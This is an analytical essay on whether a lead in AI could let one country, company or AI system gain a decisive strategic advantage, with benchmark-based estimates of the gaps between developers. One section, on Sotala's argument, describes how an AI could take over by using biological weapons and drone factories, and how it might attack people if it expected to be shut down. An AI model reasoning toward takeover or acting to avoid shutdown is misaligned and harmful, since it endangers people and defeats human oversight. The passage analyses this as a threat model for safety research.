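We cannot tell from the historical record whether AI capabilities would spread fast enough to keep power divided during a takeoff. Even the 15-year lag for recent technologies is far longer than the takeoffs that worry people most. Forethought gives about a 40% chance to a scenario in which three years of AI progress happen within four months, which is about the gap between the first Soviet and American satellites. In a takeoff that fast, rivals could not count on getting the leader's technology in time, so power would probably stay divided only if they were already close to automating their own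 research when it began.

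## The case that one power can dominate without a fast takeoff

A gradual takeoff gives rivals time to catch up with the leader, but they may still fail. Progress might speed up enough that a short head start becomes decisive, or the leader's economy might grow faster than everyone else's until theirs are negligible by comparison.

### How long a lead has to be

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a gradual takeoff could leave one project in control. He started from Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He estimated that a lead of 30 years would have been decisive in the industrial era. The equivalent lead would be three years at 10 times the speed, and a little under four months at 100 times. Kokotajlo thought leads of this length were fairly common in technology. He gave a single project or AI at least a 30% chance of being able to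 gain a decisive strategic advantage, even if Christiano's forecast was right.

Kokotajlo based the 30-year figure on imagined wars between countries from different dates. He borrowed the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above both Poland and the entire world of 1910. At sea, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought a single ship of a new type could often beat a combined fleet of the old type. A fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he added that a 30-year lead was probably not enough for much of earlier history, when technology changed slowly, which fits his idea that the lead an actor needs gets shorter as progress speeds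 up.

One commenter objected that a German army sent back to 1910 would lose the trade it depended on, and that the industry of the time couldn't supply enough fuel or steel of the right quality. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could conquer western Europe first and reorganise its economy within a year or two. The commenter expected the tanks to run out of fuel before then, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right. The same commenter suggested Afghanistan as a real case of a roughly 30-year gap, because most of the serious weapons there dated from the war with the Soviet Union that ended in 1989. The American invasion failed politically despite that gap.

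The naval example has a different weakness. Another commenter pointed out that whenever a new type of warship appeared, every country with good enough shipyards switched to it and the arms race started again, so the ability to build the new ships mattered more than designing them first. A third commenter noted that Kokotajlo's examples involve whole countries, while his conclusion is about AI projects. An aircraft company sent back 30 years would lack the materials and parts it buys from other companies. Likewise, an AI company might have software decades ahead of everyone else's but have to run it on ordinary hardware. A 30-year lead in everything, including factories and supplies, would probably still be decisive, but a lead in one technology might not be.

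Kokotajlo also responded to the objection that one project could only get so far ahead by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project either publishes a discovery or keeps it secret, and everyone can use the published ones. The project with the most secrets then has the most discoveries to work with, even if the others together discover far more. Secrets can leak, as they did in the Industrial Revolution, when Britain had laws to keep its new technology at home but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought a single company would leak much less than a national economy.

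Kokotajlo imagined a takeoff in which the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut the lead to six months. He thought six months would then be worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial era, six months is worth only 5 to 50 years. The lead therefore reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

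He later withdrew a key assumption, that a leader could probably keep the same lead in calendar time while general progress sped up. He still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, but without that assumption the argument gives much less reason to expect anyone to have such a lead.

### An edge in one dangerous ability

An AI system might not need to be ahead in general to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argued that a hard takeoff, meaning a fast one that puts AI beyond human control, would be enough for this but isn't necessary. The AI needs one offensive ability that overpowers the world's defences, and enough practical skill to keep itself running afterwards. In Sotala's example, an AI uses biological weapons that people can't defend against,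 and builds its own infrastructure with drone factories it bought legally.

If attack is easier than defence, a small edge might be enough for one power to dominate. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers adopt new technologies sooner than defenders and don't have to deal with bureaucracy or laws. They also need to succeed only once, while defenders have to stop every attack. But Schneier adds that society has mostly won so far, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it. This route to dominance therefore works only if AI makes that much damage possible before it improves the defences.

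How capable the AI has to be also depends on its goals. An AI that doesn't care about people can use cruder methods than one that wants to keep living humans happy. An AI that relies on human-run power stations can't safely attack people until it can run the stations itself, although it might take the risk if it expected people to shut it down. Vadim Kosoy commented that this dependence will weaken as people automate more of the infrastructure.

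Sotala's argument applies more to an AI pursuing its own goals than to a government. States avoid using engineered diseases partly because the diseases could spread back to their own people, a danger that an AI with no biological parts doesn't face. A government also usually wants something from the rest of the world, such as trade, that a destructive attack would ruin. The argument is therefore a good reason to worry about AI systems seizing power during a slow takeoff, but a weaker reason to expect one country to dominate the others.

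### Growing until the others hardly count

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025), Davidson considers whether a country could become dominant without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls the argument speculative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop it.

When two economies grow at the same steady percentage, their relative size doesn't change. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one today, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Advanced AI could change this by letting countries turn output into labour. A country that has automated both mental and physical work can spend its output on more chips and robots, which produce more output, which pays for still more chips and robots. Growth then gets faster as the economy gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic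 curve:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 - kY0t)

Here Y0 is the country's initial output, t is time, and k measures how strongly size drives growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Suppose that two economies start at 60 and 40, with the same k, and neither trades with the other nor copies its technology:

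| Time, measured by 60kt | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 60 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 600 | 100 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 6,000 | 118 | 51 to 1 | 98% |

The smaller economy nearly triples but still becomes almost irrelevant. Most of the change comes late, so for a long time the larger country seems to have only a modest advantage.

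The formula gives infinite output when 60kt reaches 1, so no economy could follow it indefinitely. But Davidson's argument only requires output to double every couple of years at some point. At today's growth of about 3% a year, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path, the rival stays 14 years behind. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large as its rival.

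Growth that fast would be extraordinary, but it's compatible with a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. The argument also avoids the mistake Kokotajlo found in his own, because the lead in clock time only has to last, not grow.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries trade, so Davidson treats trading blocs, rather than single countries, as the units that grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson doubts that the United States could avoid this requirement by making separate deals with other countries. Without a deal, its share of world output would shrink towards zero, so it couldn't demand very favourable terms.

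He thinks a lead in AI could by itself raise a country's share of world output above half. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share rose from 1% to 8%. American output is now about a third of everyone else's combined, and if that ratio also grew eightfold, the United States would produce a little over 70% of the world total. The same calculation gives China two thirds. Britain is weak support for this, however, because its rise took four centuries and, even as the first industrial country, it never came close to producing half of the world's output.

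An alliance could pass half without any such rise. Davidson adds up the shares of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia and gets about 50.5%. South Korea and Taiwan would add a little more. The majority is very thin, and without the European Union the bloc would fall well short.

A leading country could pull ahead even though no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chip production is spread over many countries, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace the company's machines. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, but a leader with more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterwards. It could use the threat of a break to negotiate a deal that let it pull ahead, or reduce its trade gradually and avoid any fall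 in output. If the economy came to double every year or every week, it would soon make up the loss.

This reply assumes the break hurts everyone equally. Suppose the leader produces 60% of world output, and the break cuts its output by two-thirds but the rest of the world's by only half. Both sides then produce the same amount, and the leader has lost its majority. A leader that depends on a few foreign suppliers could easily lose more than the rest of the world, at least until it has replaced them.

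### Why copying is the strongest objection

Davidson thinks a large enough country could overcome both of those problems by giving up some income for a while. Stopping the spread of technology would be much harder. Followers can copy technologies that the leader has to discover, which is partly how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for long periods in the 20th century. If followers can copy quickly enough, the 14-year gap closes and the larger economy stops pulling away.

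The leading country's own companies would help the countries behind it. When an American company sells its products abroad, it earns money but also teaches foreigners something about how to make them. The company has little reason to care about this, since the harm is mostly to America's future share of the world economy. For America to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to ban many profitable sales or charge foreign buyers for what they learned. Americans would be poorer in the short run than under free trade, and many would also object to shutting out other democracies.

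Geography makes the problem worse. Even if the United States had by far the best AI, most of the world's workers and factories would still be elsewhere. The AI would be most valuable when combined with them, so American systems might teach workers in German factories to build advanced robots, which would then build the next generation there. A ban on selling AI abroad would cost American companies much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

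In the comments, Kokotajlo compared this to colonialism. Europeans built factories, mines and railways in Africa, the Americas and India, often through peaceful trade, but those places didn't become Europe's equals. Davidson found the comparison chilling, but pointed out that the German government could tax what American companies produced in Germany. They disagree partly about whether a host country could still enforce its taxes against a much stronger power.

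They also disagreed about whether copying would speed up along with everything else. Davidson argued in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that it would, because in an economy growing 100 times as fast, goods would reach other countries sooner and businesses would adopt new products sooner. Copying also starts with clues, such as a product to take apart, so he saw no reason why AI should speed it up less than original invention. Kokotajlo's doubts about copying applied mainly to a leader whose AI is far better than anyone else's. In a gradual takeoff, followers would probably have fairly good AI, so copying remains a strong objection to using Davidson's growth argument to show that one power can dominate without a fast takeoff.

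Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, especially if obedient AI systems ran the government and the economy for it. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing limits on AI chip exports. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead. He is unsure whether the spread of technology would keep an American-led bloc below 90% of world output.

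### The fear of being excluded next

Members of a winning bloc might worry that, after they win, the richer half could trade only with each other and outgrow the other half. Bostrom's conspirators face the same problem, except that here nobody has to use force. People who foresee this might prefer a rule that no group ever outgrows the rest.

Davidson doesn't think this is a strong deterrent. People stage coups even though a coup makes the next one easier, and countries might use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He puts more weight on two other replies. A bloc united by an ideology such as democracy might reasonably expect that no smaller group within it will find an equally strong cause to unite around. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

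A commenter questioned the reply about governments, arguing that a government's power over its richest citizens comes partly from the support of the rest of the population, which might be worth much less if a few owners of AI held nearly all the wealth. The country that outgrew the world might then not stay united for long.

### Resources in space

Davidson's other argument is that a country with a temporary lead could seize resources that nobody owns yet, even without faster growth at home. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could become vastly richer than one confined to it, provided it had enough raw materials to use the energy.

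It's less clear that this would create dominance where none existed. A country with 60% of world output might capture only 60% of the new energy, and its rivals would have a strong reason to prevent it from taking more. For space to produce a single winner, the first country to arrive would need an advantage that grew with its early gains, or have to persuade the others that their independence was safe. Davidson thinks this is plausible but doesn't try to settle it.

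He is more confident that space could make an existing lead permanent. Suppose better technology has given one country 90% of world output. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, it stops pulling ahead and the others eventually catch up. But if it has already taken 90% of the solar system's resources by then, its rivals can match its technology and still be much poorer.

### Whether growth would be this fast

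*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) examines the chance of "explosive" growth, defined as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At that rate output doubles in a little over two and a half years, close to what the argument about outgrowing the world requires. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect even AGI to speed up growth very much, and the record of the last 150 years supports them, since output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate. Over the last 10,000 years, however, growth in world output has accelerated greatly. Davidson's explanation is that for most of that time higher output led to more people as well as more capital and technology, until richer societies began having fewer children. AI workers could restore the link between higher output and a larger workforce.

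*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and elsewhere, surveyed 69 leading economists, as well as AI specialists, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US economic growth of only about 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2%. At 2.5%, output takes 28 years to double. According to Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026), the experts thought the fastest scenarios could bring growth not seen since World War II.

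The median forecasts don't directly test Davidson's model, because its feedback loop needs machines that can do both physical and mental work, and the respondents may not expect such machines soon. But until that loop starts, a country with a larger economy doesn't automatically tend to pull away. Its lead in AI might make it richer or better armed, but it would have to gain dominance in some other way.

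## How far apart the leading developers are

A leader's chance of staying ahead depends partly on how far ahead it is when AI progress speeds up. In late 2026 the top American companies were within weeks of each other. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were roughly three to seven months behind the best closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. The best Chinese models were about as far behind, largely because the best open-weight models were Chinese.

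### Measuring a lead in time

Researchers can't observe how long a follower will need to catch up, so they measure its lag, which is the time since the frontier first reached the follower's current best score. The lag is a good estimate of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level only if the follower keeps trailing by the same amount of time.

The method needs a scale that covers several years, and no single test provides one, because models soon get nearly every question right. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many standard tests, called benchmarks, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply its scores rise with ability, then gives each AI model the ability score that best fits all its results. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, released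 in August 2025, at 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models that didn't reason this way had improved by about 6 points a year.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3. The first model to score higher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.6 on 5 March, which puts K3 133 days behind. But K3 also beat GPT-5.3 Codex, which had set the record on 5 February, 161 days before K3's launch. Both are reasonable estimates of K3's lag, because the record jumped from below K3's score to above it. Lag estimates are least exact just after a big jump in the record. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, the same two calculations give 34 days and 130 days.

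### The leading American developers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, five points is more than four months of progress. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2. Google was close behind. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Neon third on its own index that month, and another Gemini 4 model had been first on that index in late October.

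Such reversals are common. Epoch AI's scores show that in late May 2026 Anthropic's best public model scored at a level OpenAI had passed 84 days earlier. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and took a narrow lead. Google held the record in November 2025, but its best score in August 2026 was at a level OpenAI had passed five months earlier.

Leading developers now release models so often that a company that falls behind in public can be ahead again within weeks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025, compared with every 213 days in the period up to 2024. This pace makes it hard to name a single leader, and a public lead of a few weeks could easily disappear before the company holding it did much with it.

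### Open-weight and closed models

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had been an average of 3.5 months behind the best closed models since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 points, but it varied a lot. For example, in mid-2024, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

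Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026 and found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. The method had changed, so the small increase may not be real. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better.

The four-month lag depends heavily on the word "significantly". Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time, so a model that is probably worse can pass. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. At the long-run trend of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap is about seven months of progress. Four months is therefore close to the shortest lag consistent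 with the data, and six or seven is a better central estimate.

The choice of benchmarks matters as much. Developers can train their models on problems that resemble public tests, and may fail to remove the test questions from the training data. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to match each score that a closed model had already reached. Open models were about four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Part of the difference may arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect private questions, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores.

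More recent estimates of the lag are shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November, and it grew even though neither model changed. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until the next strong open release, so figures from launch day make the follower look closer than it usually is. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

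Lags also differ by skill. Epoch AI's collection of studies, *Open-weight models*, gives an October 2026 estimate that open models are six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, they were about seven months behind.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got similar results for cyber ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence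 because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because it couldn't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

Comparing the lengths of tasks that models can complete makes a lag more concrete. The evaluation group METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks. At that rate, a leader four months ahead can do tasks about 2.2 times as long as a follower can (2^(4/3.6)), so when the leader can do 27-hour tasks, the follower can do tasks of about 12 hours.

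### The United States and China

In a comparison starting in 2023, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier was American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a somewhat longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 matched American models only two months old. CAISI belongs to the government of one of the competing countries, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that the developers could not have trained on. V4 lagged American models most on several of the tests that DeepSeek had not reported.

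CAISI's results also show that a gap in percentage scores is a poor measure of a lead, because the gap depends on the test. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. Both models scored 96% on one set of maths competition problems, so the maths results alone would suggest that China had caught up.

CAISI deals with this by scoring models on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above V4, so its odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. If V4 solves an easier task 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 can be at most five points better. The same difference in ability can therefore look large or small, depending on how hard the test is.

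Estimates for a single model can also differ widely. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) applied several methods to Kimi K3. The table also includes the result from Raschka, who counts from the day the model's parameters became public.

| Scale | Method | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Nearest American models above and below it | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
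| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Trend lines for each country | 2.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | First closed model to match it | 95 days |
| ECI | Nearest American models above and below it | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI | Trend lines for each country | 6.1 months |

Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight in its Intelligence Index to agentic work and short coding tasks, and K3 is strong at coding. The ECI adjusts more for how hard each benchmark is. K3 did worse on difficult mathematics, where it was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Neither scale is obviously better for judging who might automate AI research first, because coding and solving unsolved problems are both large parts of that work.

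Government testers found K3 weaker than the shortest of these lags would suggest. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models. CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. K3 also fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis's ranking in July to ninth by mid-September, after several American companies had released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

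Only a few companies hold the American lead. In August 2026, the best models from Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were about six months behind the frontier on the ECI. They scored slightly below those from Moonshot and Alibaba, though within the margin of error. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all slowed down that summer, the United States would have had little or no lead over China.

### Whether the gaps are shrinking

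Cloutier and colleagues think open models are catching up with closed ones faster. They divide the years since 2022 into three eras, dominated in turn by larger models, reasoning and agents, and use different benchmarks for each. They measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the agent era, it took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

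Three eras are very few from which to infer a trend, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the models and benchmarks partly by judgement. Faster progress could also explain the first halving. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. If everyone improves twice as fast, a follower closes a gap of the same size in half the time. While open models were matching the first closed model of each era, closed developers had moved on to better models.

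Other measurements differ on whether the gap is widening or narrowing. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had since grown on both public and private tests. UK AISI found that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. AISI warned that this didn't show whether open models would soon match the large jump that the best closed models made in April 2026.

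Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supports the view that the gap between open and closed models is narrowing. On 1 September the best open model was five ECI points behind, compared with Epoch's average of eight earlier in the year. But that was a few weeks after Kimi K3 came out, when the gap was likely to be small. Mozilla also estimated that closed models could do METR tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, but that time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in a little under a year. However, METR's November estimate was a doubling every 3.6 months, so closed models have probably been improving faster than Mozilla calculated.

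The lag of open and Chinese models has gone up and down by several months since 2023, so these results don't establish that they are steadily catching up or falling further behind. But a lag of a given length now represents more progress than it used to. Four months is nearly five ECI points at the recent rate, compared with two at the rate before reasoning models.

### Models the public can't use

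These measurements use release dates, but companies can use their own models long before releasing them. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates is about as capable, became available to the public on 9 June.

A delay like this hides part of the leader's lead, but the follower may also hold models back:

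Lag in internal ability = lag between releases + leader's delay - follower's delay

Cloutier and colleagues estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable. If a follower four months behind in public had waited only one month to release its own model, it would really have been almost seven months behind. OpenAI had earlier waited even longer, releasing GPT-4 218 days after finishing its training. These delays suggest that the real gap is often longer than the public one, but because long delays are not new, they don't show that the gap has been growing. The tie between Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026 may also be misleading, because either company might have had a much better unreleased model.

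In July 2026, scaling01 forecast how long after the announcement of Mythos Preview Chinese companies would need to match it. The central estimates for Moonshot and Z.ai were a little under nine months, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. Moonshot may have been faster than that. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index when Kimi's parameters became public in November, about seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. But that index has been more favourable to Moonshot's models than the ECI, so this result isn't a reliable test of the forecast.

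Even an accurate estimate of a follower's lag may not show how well the follower could do on its own. Some Chinese developers have used distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. scaling01 attributes at least part of their progress to distillation, but outsiders don't know how much. A follower that depends on it heavily may match each American model within months of release and still be unable to make the next advance itself. Its lag could grow quickly if the leader kept its best models private.

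## What a faster takeoff does to a lead, large or small

If AI research becomes ten times as fast, a lead of four months could shrink to 12 days, or it could stay at four months and amount to more than three years of progress at today's pace. The outcome depends mostly on what makes the follower speed up. If the follower speeds up at the same moment as the leader, the lead shrinks, but if it first has to reach the stage of research at which the leader sped up, the leader gets far ahead in the meantime.

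### Kokotajlo's correction

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument for a decisive lead failed because he overlooked this difference. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* notes that if everyone discovers ideas ten times as fast, the leader needs ten times as many ideas that no one else has to be three years ahead. He now thinks that, for a project responsible for only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

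The two cars on a motorway ramp stay three seconds apart only if nobody shares any research. Kokotajlo supposes instead that the leading project makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. Public research is then like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, so the second car gets most of its acceleration at the same moment as the first, rather than three seconds later. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

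Suppose two AI companies are four months apart and both progress at one unit a month, with 0.9 units coming from public research and 0.1 from their own. Public research then becomes ten times as productive. Each company's own research does too, but only once the company reaches the level the leader had when the speedup began. The leader now moves at 10 units a month and the follower at 9.1, so the follower reaches that level in about 13 days. By then the leader is 4.4 units ahead, up from 4, but its lead in time has fallen from four months to about 13 days.

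Kokotajlo chose the 10% figure as an illustration, and the leading AI companies probably depend less on public research than that. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay on the state of AI in the second quarter of 2026, leading American companies now rarely publish their advances. But they sell AI systems that write code, which their rivals' researchers can use. The essay reports that engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Anthropic's Claude to Google's own tools, and that several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch. A publicly available coding tool speeds up research at many companies at once, much as public research does.

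Kokotajlo expected spying and leaks to speed up less than AI research, which would make it easier to keep secrets long enough to use them. He thought this probably made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier accelerations, but he wasn't sure it was enough to make up for the clock time a lead automatically loses when progress speeds up.

### Four ways a four-month lead can develop

Suppose one company is four months ahead of another, and each makes one unit of progress a month. The leader then automates its research and makes ten units a month.

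In Case A, the follower speeds up tenfold on the same day as the leader, perhaps because both companies bought the same AI researcher from a third party. The leader stays 4 units ahead, but the follower now covers 4 units in 12 days.

In Case B, each company speeds up only when its own AI is good enough to automate research. By the time the follower reaches that point, the gap has grown to 40 units, but the leader is still four months ahead.

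In Case C, the follower can copy each of the leader's advances after one month, so it stays one month behind and the gap settles at 10 units. A follower that could already copy everything this quickly would not have started four months behind. Case C therefore assumes that the follower gets better at copying during the takeoff, for instance by stealing the leader's files or using AI to study its products.

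Case D is Case B with a ceiling on progress. The ceiling leaves room for six more years of progress, or 72 units, which is the low end of Forethought's range. The leader reaches it a little over seven months after speeding up, and the follower catches up four months later. However fast the takeoff, the leader has the best possible AI to itself only for as long as its lead in clock time.

The table gives the gap in units at different times after the leader speeds up.

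| Case | At the start | 1 month | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | Lead in clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both speed up at once | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 days |
| B: each automates its own research | 4 | 13 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 4 months |
| C: copying takes one month | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 month |
| D: ceiling at 72 units | 4 | 13 | 40 | 32 | 0 | 4 months, then none |

When the follower has to automate its own research or copy the leader, and progress is still below any ceiling, one rule gives the size of the gap:

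Lead in progress = speed × the smaller of the original lead and the copying delay

Speed here means the leader's speed, as a multiple of today's rate. If the leader is still accelerating, it means the leader's average speed over the period. The rule doesn't apply to Case A, because the follower's speed in that case doesn't depend on how advanced its own AI is.

By this rule, a faster takeoff helps the leader even when rivals can copy its advances. A one-month copying delay amounts to a lead of 10 units at tenfold speed and 30 at thirtyfold speed, provided the delay doesn't shrink as research speeds up.

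Forethought gives only about a 20% chance of ten years of progress happening in one, so a tenfold speedup is not a safe assumption. It expects a thirtyfold speedup only if somebody finds a radically new approach to AI. A four-month lead is worth one year of progress at today's pace if progress is three times faster, and ten years if it is thirty times faster.

Forethought's model assumes that AI software currently doubles in efficiency every three months, so the same chips can do twice as much. A four-month lead today therefore makes the leader's software about 2.5 times as efficient as the follower's. If progress were eight times as fast, efficiency would double about every 11 days. A four-month lead would then amount to almost 11 doublings, making the leader's software about 1,600 times as efficient.

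The ceiling in Case D is simpler than the one in Forethought's model, where improvements get harder to find as software approaches its limits. In that model, the leader would slow down before it reached the ceiling, so the gap would start closing sooner. The leader can also keep gaining power after its software stops improving. During its four months alone at the ceiling, it might build or seize things that its rivals couldn't easily match afterwards.

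### When the leaders are almost tied

The top American companies were only weeks apart in late 2026, so the first to automate its research might do so just before the second. At tenfold speed, a two-week lead equals 20 weeks of progress at today's pace, or nearly five months. That is more progress than the four-month lead in the example represented before anyone sped up.

It is less clear whether five months' worth of progress is enough for dominance. At Forethought's median speed-up of eight times, software would double in efficiency only about 1.2 times in two weeks, so a two-week lead would make the leader's software 2.3 times as efficient as the follower's. A rival with 2.3 times as many chips could make up for that. It would need about 1,600 times as many chips to make up for a four-month lead. A fast takeoff can therefore turn a near-tie into a real advantage, but other differences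 between the companies could still outweigh it.

Computing power is the most obvious of these. A company needs chips both to run its AI researchers and to test their ideas, so a company with more chips can move faster with equally good AI. Suppose the follower starts later but, at every stage, moves s times as fast as the leader did at the same stage. It then draws level after

time since the leader automated its research = lead in clock time × s/(s - 1)

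If the follower is 20% faster, s is 1.2 and it catches up after six times the original lead. A two-week lead lasts three months, and a four-month lead lasts two years. This holds even if both companies keep accelerating. But if the takeoff takes less than three months, a company with a two-week lead still finishes first.

According to an estimate cited in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, OpenAI was contracting for about twice as much future data-centre capacity as Anthropic. If this doubled the speed of its research, OpenAI could make up a two-week lag in a month. The speedup would probably be smaller, because data centres also have to serve customers and doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't double their useful output. Even so, a large difference in chips would matter far more than a two-week lead.

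If copying the leader's work takes a month, it can't shorten a two-week lead, because the follower reaches the same point sooner through its own research. But the lead may be longer than it appears. If the follower lacks an idea that it wouldn't find for a long time, the leader's advantage would last as long as it could keep that idea secret.

A company that delays releasing its best AI also gives its own researchers an advantage. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that while Claude Mythos was not on general sale, Anthropic's engineers had a better coding assistant than their rivals could buy. If a company releases each model a few weeks after its own staff start using it, rivals get the same help a few weeks late, but if it stops releasing models, they have to wait until they can build something as good.

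It is also hard to predict which company will cross the threshold first. The company with the highest overall score may not have the AI that is best at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review argued that each ability improves in bursts, as developers start working on it and find the easy improvements first. Different projects start with different strengths, so they may reach the same abilities in a different order.

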